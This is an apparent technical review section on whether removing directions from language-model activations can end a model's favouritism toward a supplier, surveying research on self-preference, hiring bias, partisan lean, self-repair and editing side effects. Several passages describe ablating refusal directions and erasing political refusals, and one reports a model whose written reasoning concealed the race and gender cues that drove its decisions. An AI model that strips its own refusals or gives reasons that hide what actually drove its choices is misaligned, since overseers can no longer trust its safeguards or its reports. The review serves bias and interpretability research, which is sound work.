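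Because the contrastive vectors come from runs sorted by outcome, they have the problem that Yuan and Vlachos identified. They may represent the decision to pick the other summary more than whatever made Llama favour its own. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference may involve several directions or a nonlinear representation, and that Llama's sensitivity to the order of the summaries may have obscured the signal.

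Disguising the text has also had limited success. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reduced judges' harmful self-preference by altering superficial cues such as word choice, but the preference rose again when the style was neutralised further. The paper's tests suggest that a judge can still recognise its own answer by the opinion it expresses. A supplier's name is easier to hide than an opinion, but an assistant might still recognise Arden from its product codes or the wording of its warranty.

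### Removing a direction for good and bad

A model might favour Arden because it represents Arden as good. If so, the direction to remove is one that represents how good something is, and experiments that removed directions like this are relevant even if they didn't involve firms.

*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) projected the direction for valence (how good or bad something is) out of Qwen3-4B and compared the model's actions in paired histories, one announcing a good outcome and the other a bad one. Removing this direction changed 8.2 percent of the model's individual actions, while removing a random direction changed about 0.5 percent. But the measured difference between its actions after good and bad announcements hardly changed, going from 0.313 to 0.303.

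In the pump example, the same proportions would mean that about 16 of 200 recommendations change while the gap falls only from 24 points to about 23. The edit could switch some recommendations to Belmont and almost as many to Arden, so the number of changed decisions is a poor substitute for the gap.

In a Gemma model, the researchers used a form of affine editing to set the component that depended on the announcement to its usual level without an announcement. The difference in actions fell from about 0.51 to 0.45, while a random edit left it near 0.51. The effect was therefore specific to the edited component, but most of the difference remained.

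*Value Entanglement* (2026) found that ordinary ablation did not reliably change models' ratings on attributes such as morality. Its researchers therefore doubled the subtraction:

h ← h − 2(h·u)u

The doubled edit subtracts the component along u twice, so a component of 3 becomes −3, whereas ordinary ablation would make it 0. This edit lowered the correlation between the model's ratings and people's moral ratings. But it reverses the information instead of removing it, so a probe with its sign flipped could still read it. Applying the edit to favour toward Arden might make the model disfavour Arden, and the gap could close or reverse even if ordinary ablation had no effect. Such a result would count as evidence from steering.

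Gilg and colleagues also found no effect from removing their direction for task preferences, even though steering along it had almost completely controlled Gemma's choices.

### Race and gender in hiring

Karvonen and Marks got much better results with demographic bias. They asked models whether to interview applicants, using résumés from a set of 120 in information technology, after excluding nine very long ones. The versions of each résumé differed only in the applicant's name, which signalled race (Black or White) and gender (male or female). The difference in interview rates is like a favouritism gap, but between demographic groups rather than between one named party and its rivals.

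Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and the results are averaged across all four. With a simple prompt, the gap between Black and White applicants stayed below 2 points in all four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta as the employer, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to 11. Across all models and settings, gaps reached 12 points, and they always favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description did not change this pattern in the commercial models they tested.

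The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

To remove the bias internally, Karvonen and Marks computed race and gender directions from short synthetic scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit. They then ran the four open models on the real résumés, applying affine editing at every layer and token. The gaps typically fell below 1 point and were always below 2.5. In settings without bias, the models' average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points, so they had not simply started rejecting everyone. Most models' scores on a general knowledge test fell only slightly.

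Removing the directions also reduced favouritism based on a cue that was not used to find them. Karvonen and Marks anonymised the résumés and added an alumni network from one of four universities. Howard and Morehouse are historically Black institutions, while Georgetown and Emory have mostly White students. The models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse. The edit, built from explicit signals such as names, reduced this gap too, typically to less than 2.5 points. The universities may differ in prestige and other ways, but removing a direction that carried only information about names would not have reduced the gap. The result suggests that the models use a shared representation of race for names and universities.

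An earlier attempt was less successful. According to Karvonen and Marks, Nguyen and Tan (2025) erased a subspace for race from two smaller models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. Nguyen and Tan found the subspace with Distributed Alignment Search, which trains a subspace until swapping its contents between two runs changes the model's output as predicted. Erasing it removed about half of the bias and worked poorly on prompts with a different template. The two studies used different models, directions and edits, so it is hard to know which of these explains the difference in results.

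The small gaps that remained might also be larger for cues that Karvonen and Marks did not vary. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) tested for bias by steering gender and race directions instead of changing words in the prompt. Steering revealed substantial bias in credit and judicial decisions for most models, while changing words had often suggested little. Changing words may miss bias because many words carry some information about gender, and researchers can't vary them all.

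### Partisan leaning

Experiments on politics have used both directional ablation and LEACE. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained a probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At layer 18 of 32, the probe separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUROC of 0.945. Tam then removed the probe's direction at that layer while the model completed openings drawn from a set of 150 on contested issues.

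The results were uneven. The prompt "Bernie Sanders represents" produced a plain description of a senator from Vermont. But "Medicare for All would" continued as "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", which is a conservative framing. The completion about repealing Obamacare predicted a public health crisis, which Tam counts as left-leaning.

Tam does not report how many of the 150 completions became neutral. Tam also shows the examples beside steered completions but not unedited ones, so it is unclear how much of any lean the ablation removed.

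In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) later ran 84 openings through the same model without editing it, and the model wrote balanced text for all the political ones. It completed "Medicare for All would" with a neutral description of the policy, so on this opening the ablated model was more partisan than the unedited one. A difference in how Tam presented the prompts may explain this, since the ablated completions read like web pages and the unedited ones read like a chatbot's answers.

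The second paper also suggests that zero was a poor target for the edit. When the unedited model wrote balanced text, the component of its activations along the partisan direction averaged 0.169, on the Republican side, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Tam traced about two thirds of this average to an offset shared by all prompts. Setting the component to zero would move a typical activation by 2.4 standard deviations in the Democratic direction. Affine editing with a target of 0.169 would have removed the variation between prompts without this shift.

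The choice of direction probably mattered too. The difference in means between the parties had an AUROC of only 0.715, so its direction must differ noticeably from the probe's. As in the two-coordinate example, a new probe could therefore still detect partisanship at the same layer after the edit. Tam takes the lower AUROC as a sign that partisanship has several dimensions, but correlated coordinates can produce the same pattern even when partisanship has only one. Tam also suggests that the remaining lean may be spread through the model's weights or re-emerge in later layers.

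LEACE avoids the problem with the probe's direction because it makes the class averages equal. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, used it to test whether models refuse some requests for being political. They fitted LEACE to 150 politically sensitive prompts and 150 prompts about other taboo subjects, aiming to erase the political content but keep any harmfulness. They then measured refusals on 3,600 political prompts.

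After the erasure, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 63 percent to 15 percent, and OLMo 7B's fell from 21 percent to 9 percent. These are large effects, but a weakness of the measure is that it leaves out irrelevant and nonsensical answers. The refusal rate is the number of complete refusals divided by the total number of complete refusals, partial refusals and ordinary answers.

When Yadav and colleagues reworded the prompts to hide their political intent, without any erasure, 87 percent of Llama's answers were irrelevant or nonsensical. Its refusal rate of 27 percent was calculated only from the other 13 percent. They do not report what share of answers were irrelevant or nonsensical after LEACE, so some of the fall in refusals may come from the model failing to respond sensibly. The safety classifier LlamaGuard 3, which works by generating text, stopped functioning after LEACE.

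*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) also used directional ablation. Removing a direction for political sensitivity eliminated political refusals in every model tested, while removing a control direction never reduced them by more than 8.3 points.

### What carries over to a favoured firm

The experiments differ in what the researchers targeted as well as in how they edited the activations:

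| Study | Target | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barzdukas and colleagues | Preference for own writing | Adding a vector | Best vectors flipped 97% of unjustified choices, and many justified ones |
| *Same Outcome, Different Readout* | Good or bad news | Directional ablation | Difference in actions fell from 0.313 to 0.303 |
| Karvonen and Marks | Race and gender | Affine editing, every layer | Gaps of up to 12 points fell below 2.5 |
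| Tam | Political party | Directional ablation, one layer | Some completions neutral, others still partisan |
| Yadav and colleagues | Political content | LEACE | Refusals fell from 63% to 15% and from 21% to 9% |

Race, gender and political content are attributes of the input, and an edit can prevent later layers from using them. Valence is an evaluation that the model computes from the input, and removing its direction left nearly all of the behaviour in place. This suggests that input attributes are easier to neutralise, but the evidence is weak because the methods also differed. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer and used a neutral value, while Tam edited one layer and used zero. Tam's edit might have worked better with Karvonen and Marks's method.

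The hiring result applies best to favouritism that depends on an attribute many firms could have. GPT-4o's preference for whichever company the prompt names as its maker is a good candidate. A researcher could name dozens of companies as the maker in turn, average out the differences between them, and set the resulting component to its value for companies not named as the maker. As with race in hiring, the model would not need this information to choose fairly.

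This carries over less well to a model that has learned to favour only Arden. Because the average covers a single firm, the direction will contain more of that firm's identity, which the assistant needs for its task. The researcher would instead have to target the model's evaluation of Arden or its disposition to help Arden, and the experiments on evaluative directions give little reason to expect that removing one direction would end the favouritism.

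## Why can a behaviour survive the removal of its direction?

Adding a direction to a model's activations can control its choices even when removing that direction makes almost no difference. Gilg and colleagues found this with Gemma-3-27B's preferences between tasks, which are closely related to favouritism between entities. Several explanations fit their result, and they have different implications for a researcher who removes the Arden direction and finds the gap still at 24 points.

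### A direction that controls choices but is not needed

Steering along the probe's direction had almost completely controlled which task Gemma chose. To test removal, Gilg and colleagues projected the same direction out of the residual stream at every token, at one or more layers, and had Gemma choose between pairs of tasks again. They ran each pair with three random seeds. The majority choice matched the unedited model's in 98 to 99 percent of pairs at every layer they tested, including layer 23, where steering had worked best.

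As a control, they removed five random directions, one at a time, at the same layers. Agreement with the unedited model fell to between 75 and 96 percent. At the same rates in the pump example, removing the Arden direction would change 2 to 4 of the 200 recommendations, and removing a random direction would change 8 to 50. Even if all 4 changes went against Arden, the gap would only fall from 24 points to 20.

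Steering along the probe's direction had little effect in a second model, Qwen-3.5-122B, even though the probe predicted preferences better than the one on Gemma (a correlation of 0.946, compared with 0.874 at the layer used for steering Gemma). It moved Qwen's choices by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 for Gemma. Stronger pushes, up to twice the stream's average length, moved them by 5 to 17 points, with no steady trend. The test covered ten pairs of tasks and six layers, so it could have missed a modest effect, but not one as large as Gemma's.

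Qwen's preferences were easy to read from a direction that hardly affected its choices. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model's design may be responsible. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, and steering along a single direction tends to work less well in such models.

### Other copies of the information

The most obvious explanation for Gemma's unchanged choices is redundant encoding, meaning that other directions also carry the preference. Gilg and colleagues looked for such directions using iterative nullspace projection, repeatedly training a probe on Gemma's layer 32 activations and removing its direction. The later probes predicted preferences almost as well as the first on new tasks from the same mix of topics. But when the researchers left one topic out of the training data and tested the probes on it, accuracy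 fell sharply after the first removal.

They conclude that several directions predict preferences, but only the first generalises across topics. A later probe might have learned that Gemma likes storytelling and dislikes requests for help with fraud, without detecting how much Gemma likes a task in general. This narrow information could be enough for Gemma to choose between familiar kinds of task. Likewise, an assistant that no longer represented Arden as special in general might still represent it as the usual choice for pumps. If so, removing the direction should reduce the favouritism most on unfamiliar kinds of order.

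At least one of the other directions does more than identify topics. Across about twenty prompts that gave Gemma different personas, the second direction predicted each persona's preferences nearly as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58. The third predicted preferences for some personas but mostly failed for those whose prompts reversed Gemma's usual preferences. Gemma therefore represents preferences that change with the persona along at least two directions.

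The remaining information could also be encoded nonlinearly, in which case an ablation based on a difference in means would miss it. A nonlinear probe trained on the edited activations could detect this information, but that would not prove that the model uses it.

### Removing the wrong direction

Preferences can also stay readable even if the model has no second copy of them. As the earlier two-coordinate example showed, removing a probe's direction usually leaves part of the difference between the class averages, and a new probe can read it. Gilg and colleagues removed a probe's direction, so the remaining difference could explain both why the model's choices didn't change and why later probes succeeded.

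In the two-coordinate example, the status that survives the edit is mixed with the price, so a new probe can no longer separate the two. If a preference signal were mixed with task content in the same way, a new probe would work on familiar topics and fail on others. This might explain why those probes failed on new topics, but it is an inference from the mathematics, not a finding of the paper.

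*Centered Ablation* (2026) also found that the best direction for reading a property can be a poor choice for ablation. Of the directions it tested, ablating the one that best separated the classes was the least effective.

None of this explains why removing a random direction changed more choices than removing the preference direction. According to Gilg and colleagues, the simplest interpretation is that Gemma's choices depend on many other directions, some of which a random edit can disturb. That explains why random edits have an effect, but it is still odd that removing a direction with so much control over the choices changed fewer of them.

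One possible reason is that the edits differed in size, though this is again an inference. The control used directions of the same length at the same layers, but removing a direction changes an activation only by the amount of that direction it contains. A good probe's direction tends not to align with directions in which the activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons, so the activations may contain little of it. In the two-coordinate example, the mean squared change is ½ when the probe's direction is removed and 1½ on average when a random direction is removed. A random direction also partly overlaps with any coordinate that is always large, and removing that overlap could disturb later layers.

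Gilg and colleagues also suggest that any one direction out of 5,376 might be too small a part of the stream to matter. The control is evidence against this, since removing one random direction did have an effect. It is more plausible that preferences occupy several directions and the edit removed too few of them. A researcher could test this by removing all the preference directions together and comparing the result with removing the same number of random ones.

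### Steering beyond the normal range

If Gemma's activations contain little of the preference direction, this could also explain why steering worked so well. The strongest steering pushed the two tasks' tokens in opposite directions by 6 percent of the stream's average length, creating a difference of 12 percent. In a space of 5,376 dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically about 1.4 percent of its length (1/√5,376). The steering may therefore have created a much larger difference between the tasks than Gemma ever produces by itself. A probe can still detect a tiny natural difference by multiplying it by a large weight.

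Pushing a model's activations along a direction can also affect behaviour through a part of the model that is normally inactive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that editing a few directions can activate such a "dormant parallel pathway". The model then behaves as if a feature had changed, even though the feature normally has no influence through that pathway.

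A direction can identify an entity and steer the model without causing the model's usual favouritism. Suppose a model favours Arden because of something outside two coordinates of its activations. The first coordinate is +1 for Arden and −1 for other suppliers, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on ordinary prompts, but a later layer would make the model favour any supplier for which it was positive. A probe along the direction v = (0.995, 0.1) identifies Arden perfectly, using the first coordinate. Adding 10v at Belmont's tokens raises the second coordinate by 1, so the model starts to favour Belmont. Removing v from Arden's activation, (1, 0), changes the second coordinate by only about 0.1, so the model still favours Arden.

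One way to check for this problem is to compare the effect of copying a single direction from another prompt with the effect of copying the whole activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) does this on a test where a model must complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. In one of the examples from Makelov and colleagues, copying a single misleading direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent, while copying the layer's whole output changed it by 8 percent. The larger effect of the single direction suggests that copying it made the model do something it does not normally do.

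The check isn't decisive, because a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine also had a larger effect than copying everything. Other researchers have replied that effects through dormant pathways can still be meaningful.

### The name is still in the prompt

An edit that removes Arden's status leaves the word "Arden" in the prompt and most of the model's information about the firm intact. Suppose a researcher removes the status direction at layer 20. The vector at Arden's name still identifies the firm, so the MLP at layer 21 can look up the status and write it back into the residual stream. Attention can then carry it to the final position. If the model normally computes the status in several layers, the later ones can restore it through the same computation they perform without the edit.

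Removing the direction at every layer prevents it from returning, but the model can still turn the firm's identity into a recommendation by another route. An attention head at the final position could read the identity directly from Arden's name and raise the probability of "Arden" without writing along the status direction. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) studies heads that do something similar in the Mary and John test, where they attend from the end of the sentence to the correct name and raise its score.

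A direction found at one layer may also have little to do with the preference at another. Gilg and colleagues trained a preference probe at each of 20 layers in Gemma. The probes' directions largely agreed with each other from about layer 26 onward, but those from layers 2 to 17 were almost at right angles to these later ones. Removing a late-layer direction from the early layers may therefore leave their representation of the preference intact.

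The model may already have turned its preference into a decision by its late layers. Gilg and colleagues found that Gemma seems to store its choice at the token that closes the user's message. They gave the model two tasks in one order, then in the opposite order, and copied the activation at that token from the second run into the first. Copying it at all layers reversed 57 percent of the choices. Copying it at a single layer had almost no effect up to layer 24, reversed more than half of the choices at layers 28 to 34, and stopped working at layer 35.

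This token's activation seems to store both which task the model prefers and whether that task comes first or second. In a smaller test, copying the activation into a second prompt reversed about 84 percent of choices when both prompts had the same tasks, and about 31 percent when the second prompt had two unrelated tasks. Similarly, a purchasing assistant might have settled on "recommend the second quote" by a late layer, in which case removing Arden's status from that layer on would change nothing. This could explain why removal failed at layer 32 in Gemma, but not why it failed at layer 23, where steering could still change the choice.

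### A language direction that matters at the last layer

An experiment on output language also shows how much the choice of layer can matter. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) used activations from English and Chinese sentences to find the direction that best separated the two languages at each layer of Qwen 3.5-2B, then set the component along that direction to its average over both languages, one layer at a time. This hardly changed the output in the early and middle layers, but at layer 24, the last layer, it reduced the share of Chinese characters in the model's Chinese writing from about 89 percent to 17.6 percent.

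One likely reason is that no layer comes after the last one to restore the language, although Srivastav does not test this. Some of the fall could also come from damaged text. Strong steering in late layers often made the models repeat themselves, and the measure counts only Chinese characters, so garbled text in Latin letters would look like a successful switch.

Steering toward English worked across a much wider range of layers than ablation did. Srivastav describes the direction as causally useful but not strictly necessary, and suspects that the model falls back on English when the signal is missing. If the purchasing assistant had a similar default, removing Arden's status could make it recommend its default supplier, which might be Belmont or still Arden.

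### A response direction whose removal worked

*From Behavior to Mechanism* reports a much more successful removal. When a request mildly conflicted with its values, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct sometimes asked a clarifying question instead of answering. *From Behavior to Mechanism* computed the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of response, measured just before the model began to write, and removed that direction at all 80 layers.

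The experiment used 100 requests, finding the direction on one half and testing it on the other, then swapping the halves:

| Edit | Clarifying questions, first test | Clarifying questions, second test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Remove the direction | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Remove a random direction | 19 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

Removing the direction switched 32 responses from clarifying questions to answers and only 2 the other way. The random edit also changed the wording of most responses, so it affected the model, but it left the number of clarifying questions almost unchanged. A researcher would hope to see this pattern, which is the opposite of the one in Gemma.

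Several differences between the two experiments could explain this. The Llama experiment removed a difference-in-means direction instead of a probe's direction, and it did so at every layer. Gilg and colleagues also removed a representation of how much the model likes a task, while the Llama direction came from activations just before the response, in examples sorted by outcome. It may therefore represent little more than the fact that the model is about to ask a question.

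Even here, 9 and 5 clarifying questions remained, which suggests that the direction carries most of the behaviour but not all of it. Model developers can also make a behaviour harder to remove. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) edited two models' weights so that other directions carried part of the refusal signal. Removing the usual refusal direction then weakened refusals less.

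### Other components may compensate

Removing one component of a model can also change what later components do, an effect researchers call self-repair. They have found it after removing attention heads, whole layers or single neurons. Their experiments didn't remove directions for a favoured entity, but the same thing could happen after a directional ablation.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed factual sentences. They replaced the output of one attention layer with the output it had produced for a different sentence. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer than before, but this only partly compensated for the change.

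McGrath and colleagues also found a second change. Late MLP layers normally lower the score of the word the model is about to predict, but they lowered it by less when an earlier layer contributed less to that word. Both changes make a component look less important than it is. The researchers therefore distinguish a component's direct effect (how much its own output adds to the answer's score) from its total effect (how much the score falls when they replace the component and let the later layers respond).

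In the Mary and John test, other attention heads can compensate for removed ones and hide most of the damage. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three heads that do most to supply the right name in GPT-2 small. The right name's lead over the wrong one in the model's raw scores (logits) was originally 2.57, and it changed by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensated. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

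A backup head is hard to find in advance, because removing it from an intact model may do nothing. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head's effect twice:

growth of u = (effect of removing u after removing S) − (effect of removing u from the intact model)

Here, u is the candidate head and S is the set of main heads. An irrelevant head has little effect whether or not the main heads are present, while a backup head has a much larger effect once they are gone. This score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model.

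Gupta and colleagues split the compensation into parts. If D is the direct contribution of the removed heads, the loss H that remains in the final score is:

H = D − R − B − N

Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL led to 0.97 logits of compensation. Of this, 0.32 came from other heads suppressing the right name less (R), 0.51 from extra support by the remaining components (B), and 0.14 from the rescaling of the residual stream just before the model computes its scores (N).

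Gupta and colleagues found that self-repair was weaker in larger Pythia models. When they removed heads that had contributed 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter model made up for the whole loss and slightly more, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost about 0.38 logits. If this holds for other tasks and still larger models, self-repair is less likely to explain an unchanged gap in a large assistant than in the small models that researchers often use as model organisms.

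### Separating existing influences from a reaction to the edit

Compensation may not be a reaction at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that seem to step in were already responding to the removed signal before the edit. They tested this on four models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of simply deleting this signal, they changed it in steps and measured how each later component's contribution changed:

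E(λ) = own + γλ

Here E is how much the component supports the correct verdict, and λ is the strength of the signal. λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 at the midpoint between true and false, and −1 when the signal is set to its value for the opposite answer. The constant "own" is the component's support when the signal is neutral, and γ is how strongly that support depends on the signal.

Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. In the intact model, the component contributes 1 − 3 = −2, which works against the correct verdict. When the researcher neutralises the signal, the component contributes 1. It follows the same rule in both cases, although it appears to have started compensating for the loss. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 followed it reliably, and 52 of these were counterweights like this one, with a negative γ. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions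 at ±½ fairly well.

Ahmad and colleagues also found counterweights in the Mary and John test. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line with a negative slope. This challenges the description of backup heads as dormant until the main heads fail. The growth score from Gong and colleagues can't distinguish a head that switches on from one that responds steadily, because it compares only two states of the model and both kinds of head would show growth.

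Three measurements together can distinguish the possibilities for Arden:

| Measurement | Other copies already in use | Counterweights already at work | Backups that switch on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other components' support for Arden after the edit | Unchanged | Rises | Rises |
| Gap when the researcher holds those components at their earlier outputs | Unchanged | Falls | Falls |
| Their support as the researcher removes the direction gradually | Unchanged | Rises steadily from the start | Stays flat, then rises |

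The second measurement is a freezing test. Gong and colleagues removed the main heads while holding the suspected backups at their outputs from the intact model, and the correct name's lead fell sharply. In the pump example, the researcher should freeze only the components whose support for Arden grew after the edit. Freezing every later component would restore what they had computed from the Arden direction before its removal, and the gap would survive because of those restored outputs.

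The third measurement also requires control over how far the edit moves the activations. In an earlier example, the component along a direction averaged 12 for Arden and 10 for other suppliers. On the scale used by Ahmad and colleagues, 12 is λ = 1, the midpoint of 11 is λ = 0, and 10 is λ = −1. Ordinary directional ablation sets the component to zero, which is λ = −11. They found straight-line responses only between −1 and 1, so later components could respond very differently to ablation than to a neutral value. A researcher who wants to know whether backups switch on should therefore move the component gradually from 12 to 11, and perhaps on to 10, instead of jumping to zero.

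## What else does the removal damage?

An edit that closes the favouritism gap can still make the purchasing assistant worse at its job. The assistant may lose general ability, write broken text, confuse facts about Arden, or judge the pumps badly. Researchers have measured lost ability and broken text much more often than confused facts about an entity.

### General ability

The usual check for general damage is MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of school and professional subjects. Karvonen and Marks ran it before and after neutralising race and gender in their four open models. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) ran 1,000 MMLU questions before and after ordinary directional ablation of a refusal direction. Two Gemma-3 models appear in both studies:

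| Model | Edit | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | Affine, race and gender | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | Affine, race and gender | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | Affine, race and gender | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | Affine, race and gender | 73.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | Ablation, refusal | 76.4% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | Ablation, refusal | 71.2% | 71.3% |

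When Karvonen and Marks set the race and gender components to zero in early trials, Gemma-3 could no longer give valid answers, although Gemma-2 and Mistral still worked well. Zeroing a direction doesn't always break Gemma-3, since ablating the refusal direction did it almost no harm. The damage probably depends on how far zero is from the component's usual values.

Karvonen and Marks suggest that Gemma-3's unusually large activations may be responsible. Suppose every activation contains a constant part of length 10,000, at right angles to the ordinary information, which has a length of about 100. If the race direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.02 with the constant part, every applicant's activation still has a component of about 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 along the race direction. Zeroing that component subtracts about 200 units along a direction that lies almost entirely among the ordinary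 coordinates, so it shifts the ordinary information by about twice its own length. If the constant part had a length of only 100, the shift would be about 2 units.

Affine editing avoids this shift because its neutral value includes the same 200. The number of directions may also have mattered. Karvonen and Marks removed two directions at every layer and computed them separately for each, so small errors could have accumulated. Dividing the mean difference by each coordinate's standard deviation reduced the loss on MMLU in Gemma-3.

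The edit can change how a model does its task even when its MMLU score stays good. In the realistic hiring prompts, it raised Gemma-3 12B's average acceptance rate from 53.5 percent to 67.0 percent and lowered Mistral's from 39.7 percent to 32.9 percent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but the edit seems to have made Gemma-3 12B more lenient toward everyone as well as fairer. Closing a 12-point gap between two equally large groups by raising the lower one would add 6 points to the average. Doing this for both race and gender would add about 12 points at most, less than the 13.5-point rise.

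### Fluency

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) measured how removing a direction affects a model's writing. The researchers used transcripts of people retelling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a sandwich. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that brain injury can cause. The researchers computed the difference in mean activations between the transcripts of speakers with and without aphasia, then zeroed that direction after every layer while intact models did the same tasks.

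They tested 54 combinations of model, task and direction. The answer changed in all 54, and 20 of the new answers failed a fluency check that all the original answers had passed. An answer failed if it was highly repetitive or if less than 80 percent of its text consisted of English words. In three cases, removing the aphasia direction made the model sound aphasic. For Qwen3.5-9B's sandwich instructions, a classifier's probability of aphasia rose from 0.006 to 0.848.

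Removing random directions also broke text, but the researchers tested this only on models they had already damaged by switching off attention heads. They counted an edit as undoing the damage if the answer no longer showed the intended type of aphasia. Of the answers that met this standard, 35 of 53 were not fluent after removing the aphasia direction, compared with 40 of 151 after removing a random one. The researchers did not record how far each removal moved the activations, so the aphasia edits may have been larger. A direction that separates fluent from broken speech is also more likely to affect fluency than a direction for a supplier's status.

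The damage also depends on the strength of the edit, and a strength that is safe for one model may badly damage another. In *Beyond Bias Scores*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) removed a stereotype direction but multiplied the amount subtracted by an adjustable factor, α. Ordinary ablation has α = 1, the doubled edit in *Value Entanglement* has α = 2, and an edit with α = 8 strongly reverses the direction. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. At α = 8, Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity rose from 11.6 to 57.4 and its MMLU accuracy fell from 54.5 percent to 31.8 percent, while Mistral-7B's perplexity rose only from 14.0 to 14.1. A multiple-choice test may not reveal the first signs of damage, since Qwen's MMLU accuracy had hardly changed at α = 2, when its perplexity had already risen by 30 percent.

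The damage also depends on where the edit is applied. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) compared two ways of steering a model's internal features. When the researchers steered at every token, the older method's best settings made the model answer MMLU questions with fragments of web addresses. Their more selective method had only small side effects.

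Broken text can also be mistaken for a successful correction. *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives an example in which a steered model completed "Women are not suitable for" with "recruiting Afghan, but a lot of men would be. Since 1998". This contains less of a stereotype than the original completion, but it makes little sense.

### Knowledge of the entity

Removing a direction could blur which supplier is which. In the earlier example with coordinates for firm, liking, task and status, the difference between Arden and Belmont with an order at stake was (4, 1, 0, 1). Ablating that direction turns both Arden's average, (3, 2, 4, 1), and Belmont's, (−1, 1, 4, 0), into the same vector:

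(−0.33, 1.17, 4, 0.17)

The gap could close because these activations no longer distinguish the two suppliers. Affine editing along the same direction, or LEACE with the suppliers' names as labels, would have the same effect. But ablating only the status coordinate leaves Arden at (3, 2, 4, 0), which is still easy to tell from Belmont.

In a real model, the names remain in the prompt, so the confusion would probably be partial. The assistant might attribute Belmont's warranty to Arden, forget what Arden makes, or treat Arden as unfamiliar and decline to discuss it. Declining is plausible because Ferrando and colleagues found that raising one unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 decline nearly every question.

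Nobody appears to have measured this loss for a favoured entity. The closest evidence comes from unlearning, in which researchers train a model to forget chosen information. Unlearning destroys knowledge on purpose and usually changes many weights, so it can show how a loss might spread but not how much an ablation would cause.

*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) describes attempts to erase everything a model knows about an entity, including facts the researchers did not list. Earlier work found that many methods mostly erase the listed examples. If training designed to erase an entity often falls short, removing one direction is unlikely to erase everything the model knows about Arden.

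The loss may still reach other firms. *PrivUn* (2026) found that when a model unlearned personal information, the forgetting spread to related data through shared representations. The spread did not follow explicit relationships such as social networks, so a researcher could not use a list of Arden's partners and competitors to predict which firms would be affected.

*Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) tested unlearning on sales contracts between companies. Contracts between companies A and B were harder to unlearn than those between A and C because the first pair had links to more companies. The paper also tested whether a model can use a forgotten fact when the prompt supplies it. The researchers' own method did better on this test than standard unlearning, which suggests that unlearning a fact can make a model worse at using it even when it is in the prompt. A purchasing assistant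 needs this ability because the prices and warranties are in the quotes it is given.

### Judgement

Even an assistant that knows its suppliers may judge them badly after the edit. Suppose the company tests it on 200 orders in which one pump is plainly better: Arden's in 100 and Belmont's in the other 100. These are the results before the edit and after three possible edits:

| Condition | Right when Arden is better | Right when Belmont is better | Arden recommended | Gap |
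|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 98 of 100 | 86 of 100 | 112 of 200 | 12 points |
| Edit removes only the favour | 92 of 100 | 92 of 100 | 100 of 200 | 0 |
| Edit blurs the quotes | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 100 of 200 | 0 |
| Edit overshoots | 80 of 100 | 97 of 100 | 83 of 200 | −17 points |

Removing only the favour and blurring the quotes both bring the gap to zero. After the first edit, the assistant is still right on 184 orders, while the second lowers this to 140 and reduces accuracy for both suppliers. Even a good edit is expected to lose some accuracy when Arden has the better pump, because favour may have produced some of those right answers.

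If the edit overshoots, the assistant becomes biased against Arden. The contrastive vectors in *Breaking the Mirror* similarly reversed most of Llama's justified preferences for its own summaries.

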